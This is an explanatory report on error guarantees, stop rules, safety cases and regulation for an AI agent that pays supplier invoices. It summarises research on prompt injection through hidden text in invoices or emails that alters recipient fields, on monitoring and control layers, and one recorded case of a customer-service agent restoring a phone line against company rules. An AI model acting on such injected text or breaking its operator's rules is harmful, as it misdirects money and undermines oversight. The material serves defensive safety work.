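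Suppose the company sets β = 9 and counts a loss of 500 euros as a cost of 1. A 500-euro error then uses up as much of the allowance as ten errors that cost nothing. With a target of 0.1%, the agent can make at most about 53 such errors a year, costing 26,500 euros, compared with 526 errors and 263,000 euros under ordinary ACI. If the setting is capped at 1 and reports arrive immediately, a run of 500-euro errors also ends after 11 payments instead of 101.

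The company could get the same limit on losses from ordinary ACI by lowering the target to 0.01%. The difference is in the work for the clerk:

| Method | After a 500-euro error, the clerk handles every invoice for | After a 10-euro error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACI, target 0.1% | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Ordinary ACI, target 0.01% | 7 days | 7 days |
| Cost-aware ACI, target 0.1%, β = 9 | 7 days | 18 hours |

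These figures assume a step size of 0.01 and an agent whose setting equals its target when the error occurs. The cost-aware version's main advantage is that it stays strict about large losses without stopping the agent for a week after every small one.

Wu and colleagues' experiments don't clearly show this advantage. They used four simulated control problems designed to reward unsafe behaviour. In one, where a car climbs a hill, the cost-aware method with a 10% target broke the safety limit in 1.53% of steps, compared with 5.98% for ordinary ACI with the same target. But ordinary ACI with a stricter 1% target did better than the cost-aware method, with violations in 0.89% of steps, a lower average cost and a better score on the task itself.

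The method also requires a known maximum cost and prompt feedback on the cost of each error. The bank's payment limit caps the money sent, but not fines. Like ordinary ACI, the method can't prevent the first severe error.

### Separate limits for different kinds of action

Rahman and colleagues divide the fields of each command into roles, such as recipients, passwords and message text, and give each role its own threshold and error limit, so that good results on safe fields don't hide failures in dangerous ones. Their software compares each value with the user's request and with outside text, such as an email. If a value seems to draw too heavily on the outside text, the software restores a trusted value where one exists, and otherwise blocks the field or asks a person.

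The difference was large in their tests of attacks through hidden text. On one benchmark, a 10% limit on the average kept overall violations to 2.9% but let through every attacked recipient field. In the main comparison, attacks on high-risk fields succeeded in 39.7% of runs with no defence and in none with separate limits for each role.

The software also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. Agents completed 35.1% of their tasks with no defence, 25.2% when the software restored trusted values, and 9.9% when it only blocked fields. Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so an agent that could try again after a block might do better. When attackers avoided reusing their exact text, keeping violations within the limit required blocking or changing up to 84% of harmless fields.

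Rare roles are hard to certify because a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled examples for each role, and the calibration sets contained at most 22 passwords or other credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped these with other high-risk fields, so the more common fields can again mask failures in the rarest. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data, so the company has to recalibrate when attackers change their methods.

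They point out another weakness in their main measure, which divides successful attacks by all fields of a role, including those nobody attacked. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 contains hidden text meant to change the recipient. Every one of these attacks, about 263 a year, could succeed, and the agent would still meet a 0.1% limit on recipient fields. A safety claim about attacks should therefore state the share of attacks that succeed. Calibrating on attacked fields alone gives a limit on that share.

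A company can apply the same principle with ACI by running a separate copy for each kind of payment. In the earlier example, 1% of payments went to new recipients, and all 526 errors occurred among them. A separate copy with a 0.1% target would allow at most six errors a year in that group. After one error, the clerk might have to handle every payment to a new recipient for about nine weeks, but that is only 14 invoices a day because other payments would be unaffected.

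### Hard limits and stop rules

All these methods allow a failure rate or probability above zero, so they can't rule out a particular disaster, such as a single payment to a party under sanctions. Huriot and colleagues call their own ACI-based filter's guarantee "soft" rather than "hard". When a single failure can't be undone, it is more appropriate to require that the total risk vanish, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell do, or to use a rule outside the agent that makes the failure impossible.

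Lowering the statistical limit to zero eventually turns it into a hard rule. Rahman and colleagues show that their method then blocks every high-risk field that the detector flags. It still misses whatever the detector misses, so a hard rule should check something simpler than the agent's confidence, such as a payment's amount or an account number's age.

A cap on the size of each payment limits the loss from one error. Capping the number of payments per hour also limits the loss from repeated errors, such as when a software fault makes the agent pay the same invoices over and over. If the agent normally makes at most 60 payments an hour, a cap of 70 would hardly affect its work but would stop it from making thousands.

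Neither cap does much about a corrupted supplier database, because the wrong payments have ordinary amounts and go out at the ordinary speed. The company could add a narrower rule, such as at most 20 payments a day to accounts whose numbers changed in the past month. That would limit losses from wrong payments to those accounts to 10,000 euros a day. This rule works even when nobody has noticed an error, while ACI adjusts only after errors are reported. The rule would fail if the person who changed the numbers could also change the recorded dates, so the company should keep the dates outside the database.

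A stop rule turns the agent off when too many errors occur in a short time. Engineers who run online services use a similar idea. They set a target such as 99.9% availability over 30 days and call the permitted 43 minutes of failure the error budget. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up that budget, relative to the steady pace that would use it up in exactly 30 days. A common alert notifies an engineer when a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget within an hour, which is a burn rate of 14.4.

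The payments agent's budget at 0.1% is also about 43, counted in wrong payments per 30 days. But the same alert would respond to every isolated error, because one wrong payment is already more than 2% of 43. An online service may handle thousands of requests a minute, so its error rate over an hour means something. An agent that handles 60 payments needs a rule based on a small number of errors:

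| Stop when this many errors occur within an hour | False alarms if errors are independent | Most the company can lose before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 31 a year | 1,000 euros |
| 3 | About one a year | 1,500 euros |
| 4 | About one in 55 years | 2,000 euros |

The table assumes a steady error rate of 0.1%, immediate reports and a 500-euro limit on each payment. Three errors would be a sensible threshold here, since it would end a burst after 3 errors instead of 101 and cause only one false alarm a year. Catching errors that occur more slowly requires a second rule over a longer period, such as a weekly error limit, because two errors every hour would never trigger the first rule.

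When a service has used up its error budget, its engineers usually stop releasing new features and work on reliability, but the service keeps running. ACI instead makes the agent defer more. Uncapped ACI can also accumulate unused error allowance for years, whereas under a 30-day budget, older successes no longer count. Both methods treat errors as interchangeable, which is reasonable for minutes of downtime but not for leaked records or illegal payments.

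Stop rules depend on fast error reports. If the company reconciles payments once a day, the agent can make a full day of wrong payments before the rule stops it. The company should therefore also count signs that appear sooner, such as payments that the bank returns, rejections by the sanctions check or a sudden rise in changed account numbers. It should also require someone to find the cause before restarting the agent. If the agent restarted automatically every hour, a rule that stops it after three errors would still allow 72 errors a day.

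### The price in deferrals

A strict error limit requires a minimum amount of human work, whatever method the company chooses. Let μ be the average loss if the agent acted on everything, α the target for the average loss among actions taken, and M the largest loss from one action. Suppose the agent acts on a share p of its inputs. Those inputs account for at most αp of the total loss, and the deferred ones for at most M(1 − p). So

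$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p),$$

and solving for the deferred share gives Kotte's result:

$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

If every error counts as a loss of 1, M = 1 and μ is the error rate. Suppose the payments agent would get 5% of invoices wrong if it never deferred. To cut this to 0.1%, it has to defer at least 4.9% of invoices, or about three an hour.

That minimum assumes that the agent knows exactly which invoices it would get wrong, which no real confidence score achieves. Kotte compared six scores on open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The best general-purpose score asked the model the same question ten times and measured how often the answers agreed. On factual questions, it ranked a more reliable answer above a less reliable one about 80% of the time, but on science questions only 60%. If just one in four deferred invoices would have been wrong, the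 payments agent has to defer about 20% of them:

| Errors if the agent never asked | Minimum invoices an hour for the clerk | If one in four deferred invoices would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5% | 3 | 12 |
| 20% | 12 | 48 |

A developer can estimate μ on past invoices before choosing a method. If the resulting minimum deferral rate is more than the staff can handle, better calibration won't help. The company needs a better model, a looser target or an easier set of invoices. In Kotte's tests on finding names in news articles, moving from the smallest model to the largest cut the average loss from 42% to 24%, which lowered the minimum deferral rate for a 10% target from 35.6% to 15.6%.

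The minimum also changes from hour to hour. When a corrupted database makes every proposed payment wrong, μ rises to 100%, and the method can meet the target only by deferring all 60 invoices an hour. A method that responds correctly to a burst of errors therefore sends every invoice in the burst to the staff.

For the overloaded clerk described earlier, nine hours of full deferral left 360 invoices waiting. The clerk can answer 20 an hour, so a new invoice has to wait 18 hours. Once someone repairs the database, the clerk's normal work leaves time for only eight extra invoices an hour, so clearing the queue takes 45 more hours.

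The greater danger is that the clerk tries to keep up. At sixty invoices an hour, the clerk has one minute for each instead of the three minutes needed. A hurried clerk may approve whatever the agent proposes, especially when the account number matches the corrupted database, and ACI would not count those payments as errors.

The company should therefore decide in advance what happens when the queue grows. Unanswered invoices should stay unpaid, apart from urgent ones that a second employee checks against records outside the database. When the queue passes a set length, such as 40 invoices, staff should stop reviewing invoices one at a time and look for a shared cause, such as a changed account number, since finding it may resolve dozens of cases. The company can test the arrangement by sending the clerk 60 invoices an hour for a morning, some with planted errors, and counting how many of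 the faulty ones the clerk approves.

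## Writing the claim into a safety case

Whichever guarantee the company chooses for the payments agent covers only part of what a regulator or customer needs to know. A safety case has to explain how that guarantee, together with the other evidence, supports a decision about whether the agent may be used.

### How a safety case is built

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries followed, often after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

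*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "wrong payments will cost at most a million dollars this year". Evidence is material that readers can trust, such as test results, logs or proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers sometimes leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which evidence sits directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader could accept all of that evidence and still not know why it supports the claim.

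*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to build a safety case step by step, using an insulin pump as the example. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The developer first defines the terms. The design document specifies which pump, the user's guide specifies routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The developer then splits the claim into one for each known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection).

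Before going a level deeper, the developer looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the developer adds this missing hazard to the list. Some defeaters, called rebuttals, are evidence that the claim is false. For example, auditors rebut a claim that there were at most 626 wrong payments in a year if they find 700. Others, called undercutting defeaters, are reasons the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Auditors would undercut the same claim by finding that nobody checks for overpayments.

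Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a possible defeater. The developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons to trust the disputed evidence, show that operators keep to the necessary conditions, or monitor for the problem during use. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its developers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and possible impact for each defeater, especially when the developer dismisses it.

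### What changes for AI

Traditional safety cases rely on a fixed design with known ways to fail. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update the model in ways the operator doesn't control. For updates, they suggest showing that the change followed a set procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements during use stay within limits fixed in advance.

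They also describe claims that hold only within a tested envelope. The system must detect when it has left the envelope and move to a safe state, for example by handing over to a person. A payments agent with an adaptive threshold is similar, but ACI reacts only after an error, so something else has to detect that the agent has left the envelope.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on tests of the finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. For the payments agent, the bank's payment limit and the separate sanctions check are such decisions. A safety case that contained only an error rate would have the weakness Feakins and colleagues describe.

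### A sound claim for the payments agent

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top-level claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the company runs a copy of the agent at its American branch, with the same number of invoices, and the bank there rejects any payment above $2,000. Leaving out version numbers, the developer could write:

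> In any 365 days, wrong payments that the agent makes without asking will total at most $1,252,000, provided that:
>
> - the agent handles at most 60 invoices an hour;
> - the operator learns of every wrong payment before the agent's next decision;
> - the controller has a target of 0.1%, a step size of 0.01, and a setting that is capped at 1, can fall below 0, and is never reset;
> - the agent cannot pay anyone while the setting is below 0; and
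> - the bank rejects every payment above $2,000.

The argument is short. Over 525,600 decisions, the capped version of ACI allows at most

$$525.6 + 101 = 626.6$$

errors, so at most 626, and each can send at most $2,000 to the wrong place. The 101 allows for a year that begins with the setting already at 1. A cautious start would save about 100 errors in the first year, but the developer can't count on that saving later.

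If the conditions hold, the claim must be true, so a reviewer can concentrate on the conditions. The claim doesn't cover the clerk's mistakes, fines, leaked data or the trouble a late payment causes a supplier. It also doesn't show that a loss of $1.25 million is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues assign the decision about whether it is to the "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

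### Checking the conditions

Each condition needs its own evidence. The last column assumes that only the condition in that row fails:

| Condition | How to check it | What the claim becomes if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator learns of every error | Plant wrong payments and count how many staff find | If staff find 80%: about 783 errors, $1.57 million |
| Reports arrive before the next decision | Compare the times of payments and error reports | If reports are a day late: 2,066 errors, $4.13 million |
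| The setting stops at 1 | Give the controller a long run of successes | If it has climbed to 11: 1,626 errors, $3.25 million |
| The setting can fall below 0 | Report an error while the setting is near 0 | If it stops at 0: about 262,800 errors, $526 million |
| The agent can't pay below 0 | Force the setting below 0 and try every route to the bank | Only the total volume limits the loss: $1.05 billion |
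| At most 60 invoices an hour | Enforce the limit in separate software | At 120 an hour: 1,152 errors, $2.30 million |
| The bank rejects payments above $2,000 | Attempt a payment of $2,001 | 626 errors, with no limit on the loss |
| Nobody resets the setting | Log every manual change | Each reset to 1 adds up to 101 errors, $202,000 |

The first row is only an estimate, because the 80% comes from a sample. The other figures are strict limits that hold however unfavourable the invoices are.

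Prompt reporting is the least realistic condition. At 60 invoices an hour, the operator has one minute to discover each wrong payment, and few suppliers complain that quickly. Each hour of delay can add as many as 60 errors, or $120,000. A one-day delay can add 1,440 errors, which raises the limit to $4.13 million. If the company learns of errors only when suppliers complain two weeks later, the limit rises to about $41.6 million. A developer who knows that the accounts department reconciles once a day should claim a limit of $4.13 million from the start, or add a safeguard that works without error reports.

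Conditions can also fail together. If reports are a day late and staff find only 80% of errors, the estimate rises to about 2,223 errors, or $4.45 million.

Pan and colleagues advise retesting after a change of model or tools. The company can keep the proof of the ACI bound, which requires no assumptions about the model. But it has to repeat the tests in the table, because new software might open another route to the bank or stop passing on error reports.

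### An unsound claim from the same theorem

A developer might instead write: "The agent is 99.9% safe, so catastrophic payments are acceptably unlikely." Written out in full, the argument is:

1. In the long run, at most 0.1% of the agent's decisions are errors.
2. Therefore, the agent is 99.9% safe.
3. Therefore, catastrophic payments are acceptably unlikely.

The theorem supports the first line if its conditions hold. The second line replaces "not an error" with "safe", which leaves out how serious the errors are. The third line doesn't follow, because it depends on the share of errors that are catastrophic, which the theorem doesn't give. If every error were a payment to a sanctioned party, the third line would be false even though the first would still be true.

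To repair the argument, the developer needs an upper limit, s, on the chance that an error is catastrophic. With at most 626 errors a year,

$$P(\text{at least one catastrophe in a year}) \le 626\,s,$$

and this holds even if the errors cluster. If the company will accept a chance of one in 1,000 a year, s can be at most about one in 626,000. Demonstrating that from experience, using the rule of three, would take about 1.9 million errors without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of errors at the maximum rate.

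The evidence has to come from the design instead. The bank's limit makes a single wrong payment of $100,000 impossible. But the phrase "catastrophic payments" obscures the danger of a burst of smaller wrong payments. Even with immediate reports, the agent can make 102 wrong payments in a day and lose $204,000. If reports arrive a day late, all 1,440 of a day's payments can be wrong, for a loss of $2.88 million.

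This objection undercuts the unsound claim without rebutting it, since nobody has shown that the agent is dangerous. Another year with an error rate of 0.1% wouldn't answer the objection, because it would only support the first line, which nobody disputes. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) treats logical fallacies as a distinct type of defeater and notes that they are often hard to identify. This one is easy to miss because "safe" means "correct" in the second line and "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" in the third.

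### Roles the guarantee can fill

A long-run average error guarantee can do four useful jobs in a safety case:

- It can bound the total of minor harms, as in the $1,252,000 claim, when something else limits the harm from each error.
- It can support a claim that recalibration works under drift. The developer can switch the model or the mix of invoices in a test and check that the recorded error rate returns to its target. The test should also measure deferrals, since the agent may recover only by asking about nearly everything.
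- It can help forecast staff workload. With prompt reports, a single error can make the agent defer everything for at most about 1,000 invoices, or 17 hours. A clerk who handles 20 an hour would end that period with about 670 invoices waiting, so the company needs three clerks on call to keep up. Past records of confidence scores can then show how many invoices the agent will defer at higher settings.
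- It can trigger a review. At the target rate, the agent makes about ten errors a week. If errors were independent, 20 or more in a week would occur by chance only about once in five years, so a week like that is a good reason to look for a cause.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends probabilistic monitoring as an early warning for severe, irreversible harms, with financial transactions among its examples. An ACI error log provides a slower warning because someone has to discover the errors first.

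In each of these roles, the guarantee covers only what is defined as an error. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of customer service agents for a phone company. The benchmark's outcome test marked 231 runs as failures. Adding checks of the company's rules and of the agent's reasons, along with an early-warning monitor, raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. ACI would have loosened its threshold after that run if an operator had given it only the benchmark's scores. Huang also warns that the 49 unflagged runs are not evidence of compliance.

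Huang sorts the requirements in a safety case into those that the evidence establishes, those that it addresses without establishing, and those that it doesn't address. Sorting the payments agent's requirements this way makes clear what the ACI guarantee can't do alone:

| Requirement | What the ACI guarantee contributes | Status with no other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| At most 626 recorded errors a year | The full argument, once the controller passes its tests | Established |
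| At most $1,252,000 lost a year | The number of errors, but not their size | Addressed |
| No payment to a party under sanctions | A limit on the number of attempts | Addressed |
| The agent and its backup don't fail together | Nothing | Unaddressed |
| No supplier's bank details reach a stranger | Nothing, unless the operator counts leaks as errors | Unaddressed |

### Combining several layers

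Most agents need more than one safeguard, so the developer has to combine evidence about each. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs three separate layers of checks, because the information they need becomes available at three different times. Its example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents. Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks its plan against the instructions and policies, and rejects a route through a bathroom with cameras on. The operational layer then checks current conditions and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

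Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, meaning that if its assumption is true, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues prove that any design with fewer than three stages either violates one of their requirements or recreates the three stages inside a single component. The proof is only as convincing as those requirements. One of them, that the policy check must finish before the agent observes the world, suits a robot with a written instruction better than the payments agent, which has to read an invoice before it has a plan to check.

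Let U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The system counts as safe only if all three do, so

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U)\,P(F \mid U, O).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require the layers to be independent. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. Someone who knows only the separate probabilities, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, can still be sure of a minimum of

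$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77.$$

The paper's other calculations contain two mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues add the chance that each pair of layers fails together, 2% per pair, to a lower limit and present the result, 0.83, as a better lower limit. It is an upper limit, because they don't subtract the chance that all three layers fail together. They put that chance at 0.4%, so the exact answer is 0.826, which is below their lower limit.

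The second mistake is that 0.826 and 0.857 are both meant to be exact values for the same system. They differ because the inputs conflict. If the user and operational layers fail together in 2% of runs, then

$$P(O \mid U) = \frac{1 - 0.05 - 0.10 + 0.02}{0.95} \approx 0.916,$$

not 0.94. To reach 0.94, the two layers would have to fail together in 4.3% of runs, which means that 86% of the user layer's failures would coincide with failures of the operational layer.

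Neither mistake affects the chain rule, but the second exposes a difficulty in using it. Bensalem and colleagues attribute the higher value of P(O | U) to the user layer filtering out bad plans, but a weakness shared by both layers would also raise it. Such a weakness would increase the product while making a backup less useful, as with two copies of one model. A reviewer should therefore also ask for the probability that both layers fail.

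ACI can't supply the conditional probabilities in the chain rule. Suppose the supplier database is correct for 99.9% of payments, and the agent gets 99.9% of payments right. If bad data causes every agent error, the data and the payment are both correct 99.9% of the time. If every agent error occurs when the data is good, they are both correct only 99.8% of the time, and the number of payments with bad data or an agent error rises from 526 to 1,051 a year. The agent's average error rate is the same in both cases.

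The simpler minimum does work with ACI, because it also applies to counts. If ACI allows 626 errors and another layer fails on at most 100 payments, at most 726 payments are affected, however the failures overlap. To use the chain rule instead, the developer needs to know how often the second layer works when the first is right. Records of what the first layer approved aren't enough, because it sometimes approves bad plans.

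Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these conditional probabilities for language-model agents, and that developers must re-estimate them after a model update. Their numbers are illustrative and based on published results for other systems. Even the most favourable, 0.857, means at least one guarantee fails in about one run in seven.

### Confirmation bias

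Critics argue that writing a safety case encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe and to overlook evidence that it isn't. Hawkins describes the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The existing safety case had missed the main dangers, and he called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

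The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made the general criticism for years. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Outside reviewers may not solve the problem. A post on a system safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argues that reviewers share the writers' bias and that prescriptive rules based on past experience would work better.

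Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* applies the criticism to AI companies. It argues that a company would probably go ahead even if its researchers couldn't make a good safety case, so the researchers would face pressure to make a bad one look convincing. It proposes a risk report that collects the strongest evidence for and against danger. It also gives the main counterargument, that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, the developer's failure to show safety sounds like a reason to stop, but the same lack of evidence sounds like permission to continue if it is described as a failure to show danger.

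Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases but call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. In response, Hawkins would require developers to search for defeaters at every step, record those they answered, and submit the case to independent review. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a countercase, a full argument that the top-level claim is false. Feakins and colleagues respond to Redwood Research that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair defence of the method, but a company still has an incentive to approve its own product.

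A countercase for the payments agent would be easy to write. Someone assigned to argue that wrong payments could cost more than $1,252,000 would soon ask when the accounts department finds errors, and a one-day delay would defeat the claim. Writing a countercase is especially useful for claims with precise numbers, because numerical measures of confidence can create what *Defeater Cards* calls an "illusion of rigor".

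Hawkins demonstrates his method only on a simple example, the insulin pump, and leaves validating it on complex systems to future work, so how much it reduces bias is unknown. The company could test its reviewers by giving them a version of the safety case with planted flaws, such as the "99.9% safe" argument or a missing reporting delay, and counting how many they find.

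## Deciding what a regulator could require

A safety case describes one system, but a regulator's rule has to work for every company it covers, including those that care more about reporting a low error rate than preventing harm. European law already requires some AI providers to supply figures like the payments agent's 0.1%, but lets the providers decide how to calculate them.

### What EU law asks for

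The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements only for "high-risk" systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it has one of the listed uses, in areas such as education and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. The payments agent, which pays a company's own suppliers, probably fits neither description, so the requirements would not apply to it, but they are still an example of how to write a rule.

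Two articles of the Act deal with error rates. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. These thresholds are pass marks for the system, not the confidence level at which an agent acts alone. A provider could choose a 0.1% error rate as its pass mark, but the article doesn't specify whether that rate should be an average, a probability for each decision or something else.

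The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Performance is hardly consistent if a system makes 526 wrong payments in nine hours and none in the rest of the year, but the article doesn't give a period over which to judge consistency. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit harmful feedback loops. ACI can create such a loop because each unnoticed error loosens the threshold, but it's unclear whether adjusting a threshold counts as learning.

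These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

No official European standard explains how to calculate the error rate. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who follows an official one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Under a draft standard on risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers are to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".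 Work on a separate accuracy standard began only on 4 August 2026 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and that standard will not be specific to any sector (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*).

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to accuracy. Providers may choose their own measure, but should explain the choice, describe how they calculated the result and report its uncertainty. If the system can no longer guarantee its minimum accuracy, it should alert a person. In one of the guide's examples, the provider of a system that looks for false complaints measures how well it ranks them above true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. That score doesn't show how many true complaints the system would reject, because that also depends on where the provider sets the cutoff.

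### Utah's first 500 patients

Utah has approved an AI system in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 5 October 2026) reported that Nolla Health could let its AI prescribe acne treatments. The system evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends a medication without an in-person visit, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

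Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 500 cases, counting what the AI proposed for the first 100 patients. By the rule of three, the error rate is then probably below 0.6%. This is good evidence that the system isn't badly broken, since a system that was wrong 1% of the time would have a 99% chance of making at least one error in 500 cases. But if it then treated 50,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 300 wrong prescriptions.

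The 500 cases would reveal much less about rare dangers and uncommon patients. A severe error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the 500. If one patient in 50 has a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, only about ten of the 500 have it, and ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% in that group.

A clean record also depends on what the reviewers can see. A physician who reads a file the same day can spot the wrong drug, but not a bad reaction three weeks later or a health problem the patient forgot to mention. Physicians may also tend to accept a prescription the AI has already written. The company could test for this by asking some of them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

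The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 at random, and a faulty update makes ten of the 400 wrong. The sample has a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. Even when it contains one, patients may have been using the wrong treatment for days.

A small trial is easier to justify here because Bruce reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Like the bank's payment limit, the list restricts the harm from one error without relying on the AI's judgement. A trial of the same 500 cases would be much harder to defend for a system that could prescribe any drug.

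The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds protections that don't depend on an error rate. The permission lasts 12 months. The company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. Any change to the approved plan needs written approval signed by all parties. A regulator could apply this requirement to every new version of the model and start the 500 cases again when the change is large.

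### How easy actions dilute the rate

Suppose an agent sends 100 of 10,000 payments to the wrong place, an error rate of 1%. If the company also counts 90,000 error-free routine steps, such as looking up a supplier's address, it can report 100 errors in 100,000 actions, or 0.1%, although the same 100 payments went wrong.

The same effect can make a useless system look accurate. If two in every 1,000 people screened have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time and misses every case. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make this point about a real skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. They claim only that the figure can't rule out that the app is useless.

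Under ACI, diluting the error rate with easy steps can also increase the harm. A 0.1% target allows about ten errors in 10,000 payments. If the company adds 90,000 easy steps, the target allows about 100 errors, and all of them can be wrong payments. If the payments agent counted ten steps for each invoice, its yearly allowance would grow from 526 errors to 5,256. At 500 euros per error, the most it could misdirect would rise from 263,000 euros to 2.6 million.

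A regulator can prevent this by specifying the unit to be counted. For the payments agent, the unit could be one supplier invoice, however many steps it takes. Suppliers determine how many invoices arrive, so the company can't easily inflate the number. The company should also report the number of errors, the money lost, and the error rate among payments the agent made on its own.

### What the rule has to fix

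For the payments agent, a rule that accepts an average could look like this:

| What the rule fixes | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Action | One supplier invoice |
| Error | A payment to the wrong party, of the wrong amount or made twice, whenever anyone discovers it |
| Who labels errors | The company, with an outside auditor who measures how many errors its staff miss |
| Window | Errors on at most 0.1% of invoices in any 365 consecutive days |
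| Short windows | At most 20 errors in any seven days |
| Severity | Separate limits for each class of harm, and no allowance for payments to sanctioned parties |
| Updates | A separate count for each version, as well as the total |
| Duty to stop | Three errors within an hour stop the agent until a named person has found the cause |

A company could exploit an error limit that applies to each calendar year. Its agent could make 526 wrong payments in the last nine hours of December and another 526 in the first nine hours of January. Each year would still end with an error rate of 0.1%, despite 1,052 wrong payments in less than 18 hours. A limit on any 365 consecutive days would prevent this.

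A rolling limit also affects how a company sets ACI. With a step size of 0.01 and a cap at 1, ACI can exceed its target by up to 101 errors in any period. The company would therefore need a target of about 0.08% to guarantee at most 526 errors in every 365 days. A 30-day limit of 0.1% would allow only 43 errors, and one long burst could exceed that no matter how low the target is. The company would then need a larger step size or a separate stop rule.

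Error limits for short periods work better as counts than as percentages, because one wrong payment among about 60 in an hour is already an error rate of 1.7%.

The rule also has to prevent companies from benefiting when they overlook errors. Suppose one company's true error rate is 0.12% and its staff find 95% of the errors, while another's is 0.2% and its staff find 40%. The first reports 0.114% and breaks the rule. The second reports 0.08% and passes, although its agent is worse. An auditor can correct for this by planting errors to estimate the share that each company's staff find. Utah's agreement provides for state-vetted outside auditors, who can use patient data with names removed for statistical checks.

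A regulator could require two error counts, one that restarts with each update and one that continues across updates. The continuing count prevents a company from erasing a bad record by releasing a new version. The restarting count is needed because an old version's low error rate can hide a new version's high one. Suppose the old version gets 0.05% of payments wrong for 11 months, and its replacement gets 0.6% wrong in the twelfth. The year ends with about 504 errors, within the 0.1% limit, although the new version's error rate is six times that limit.

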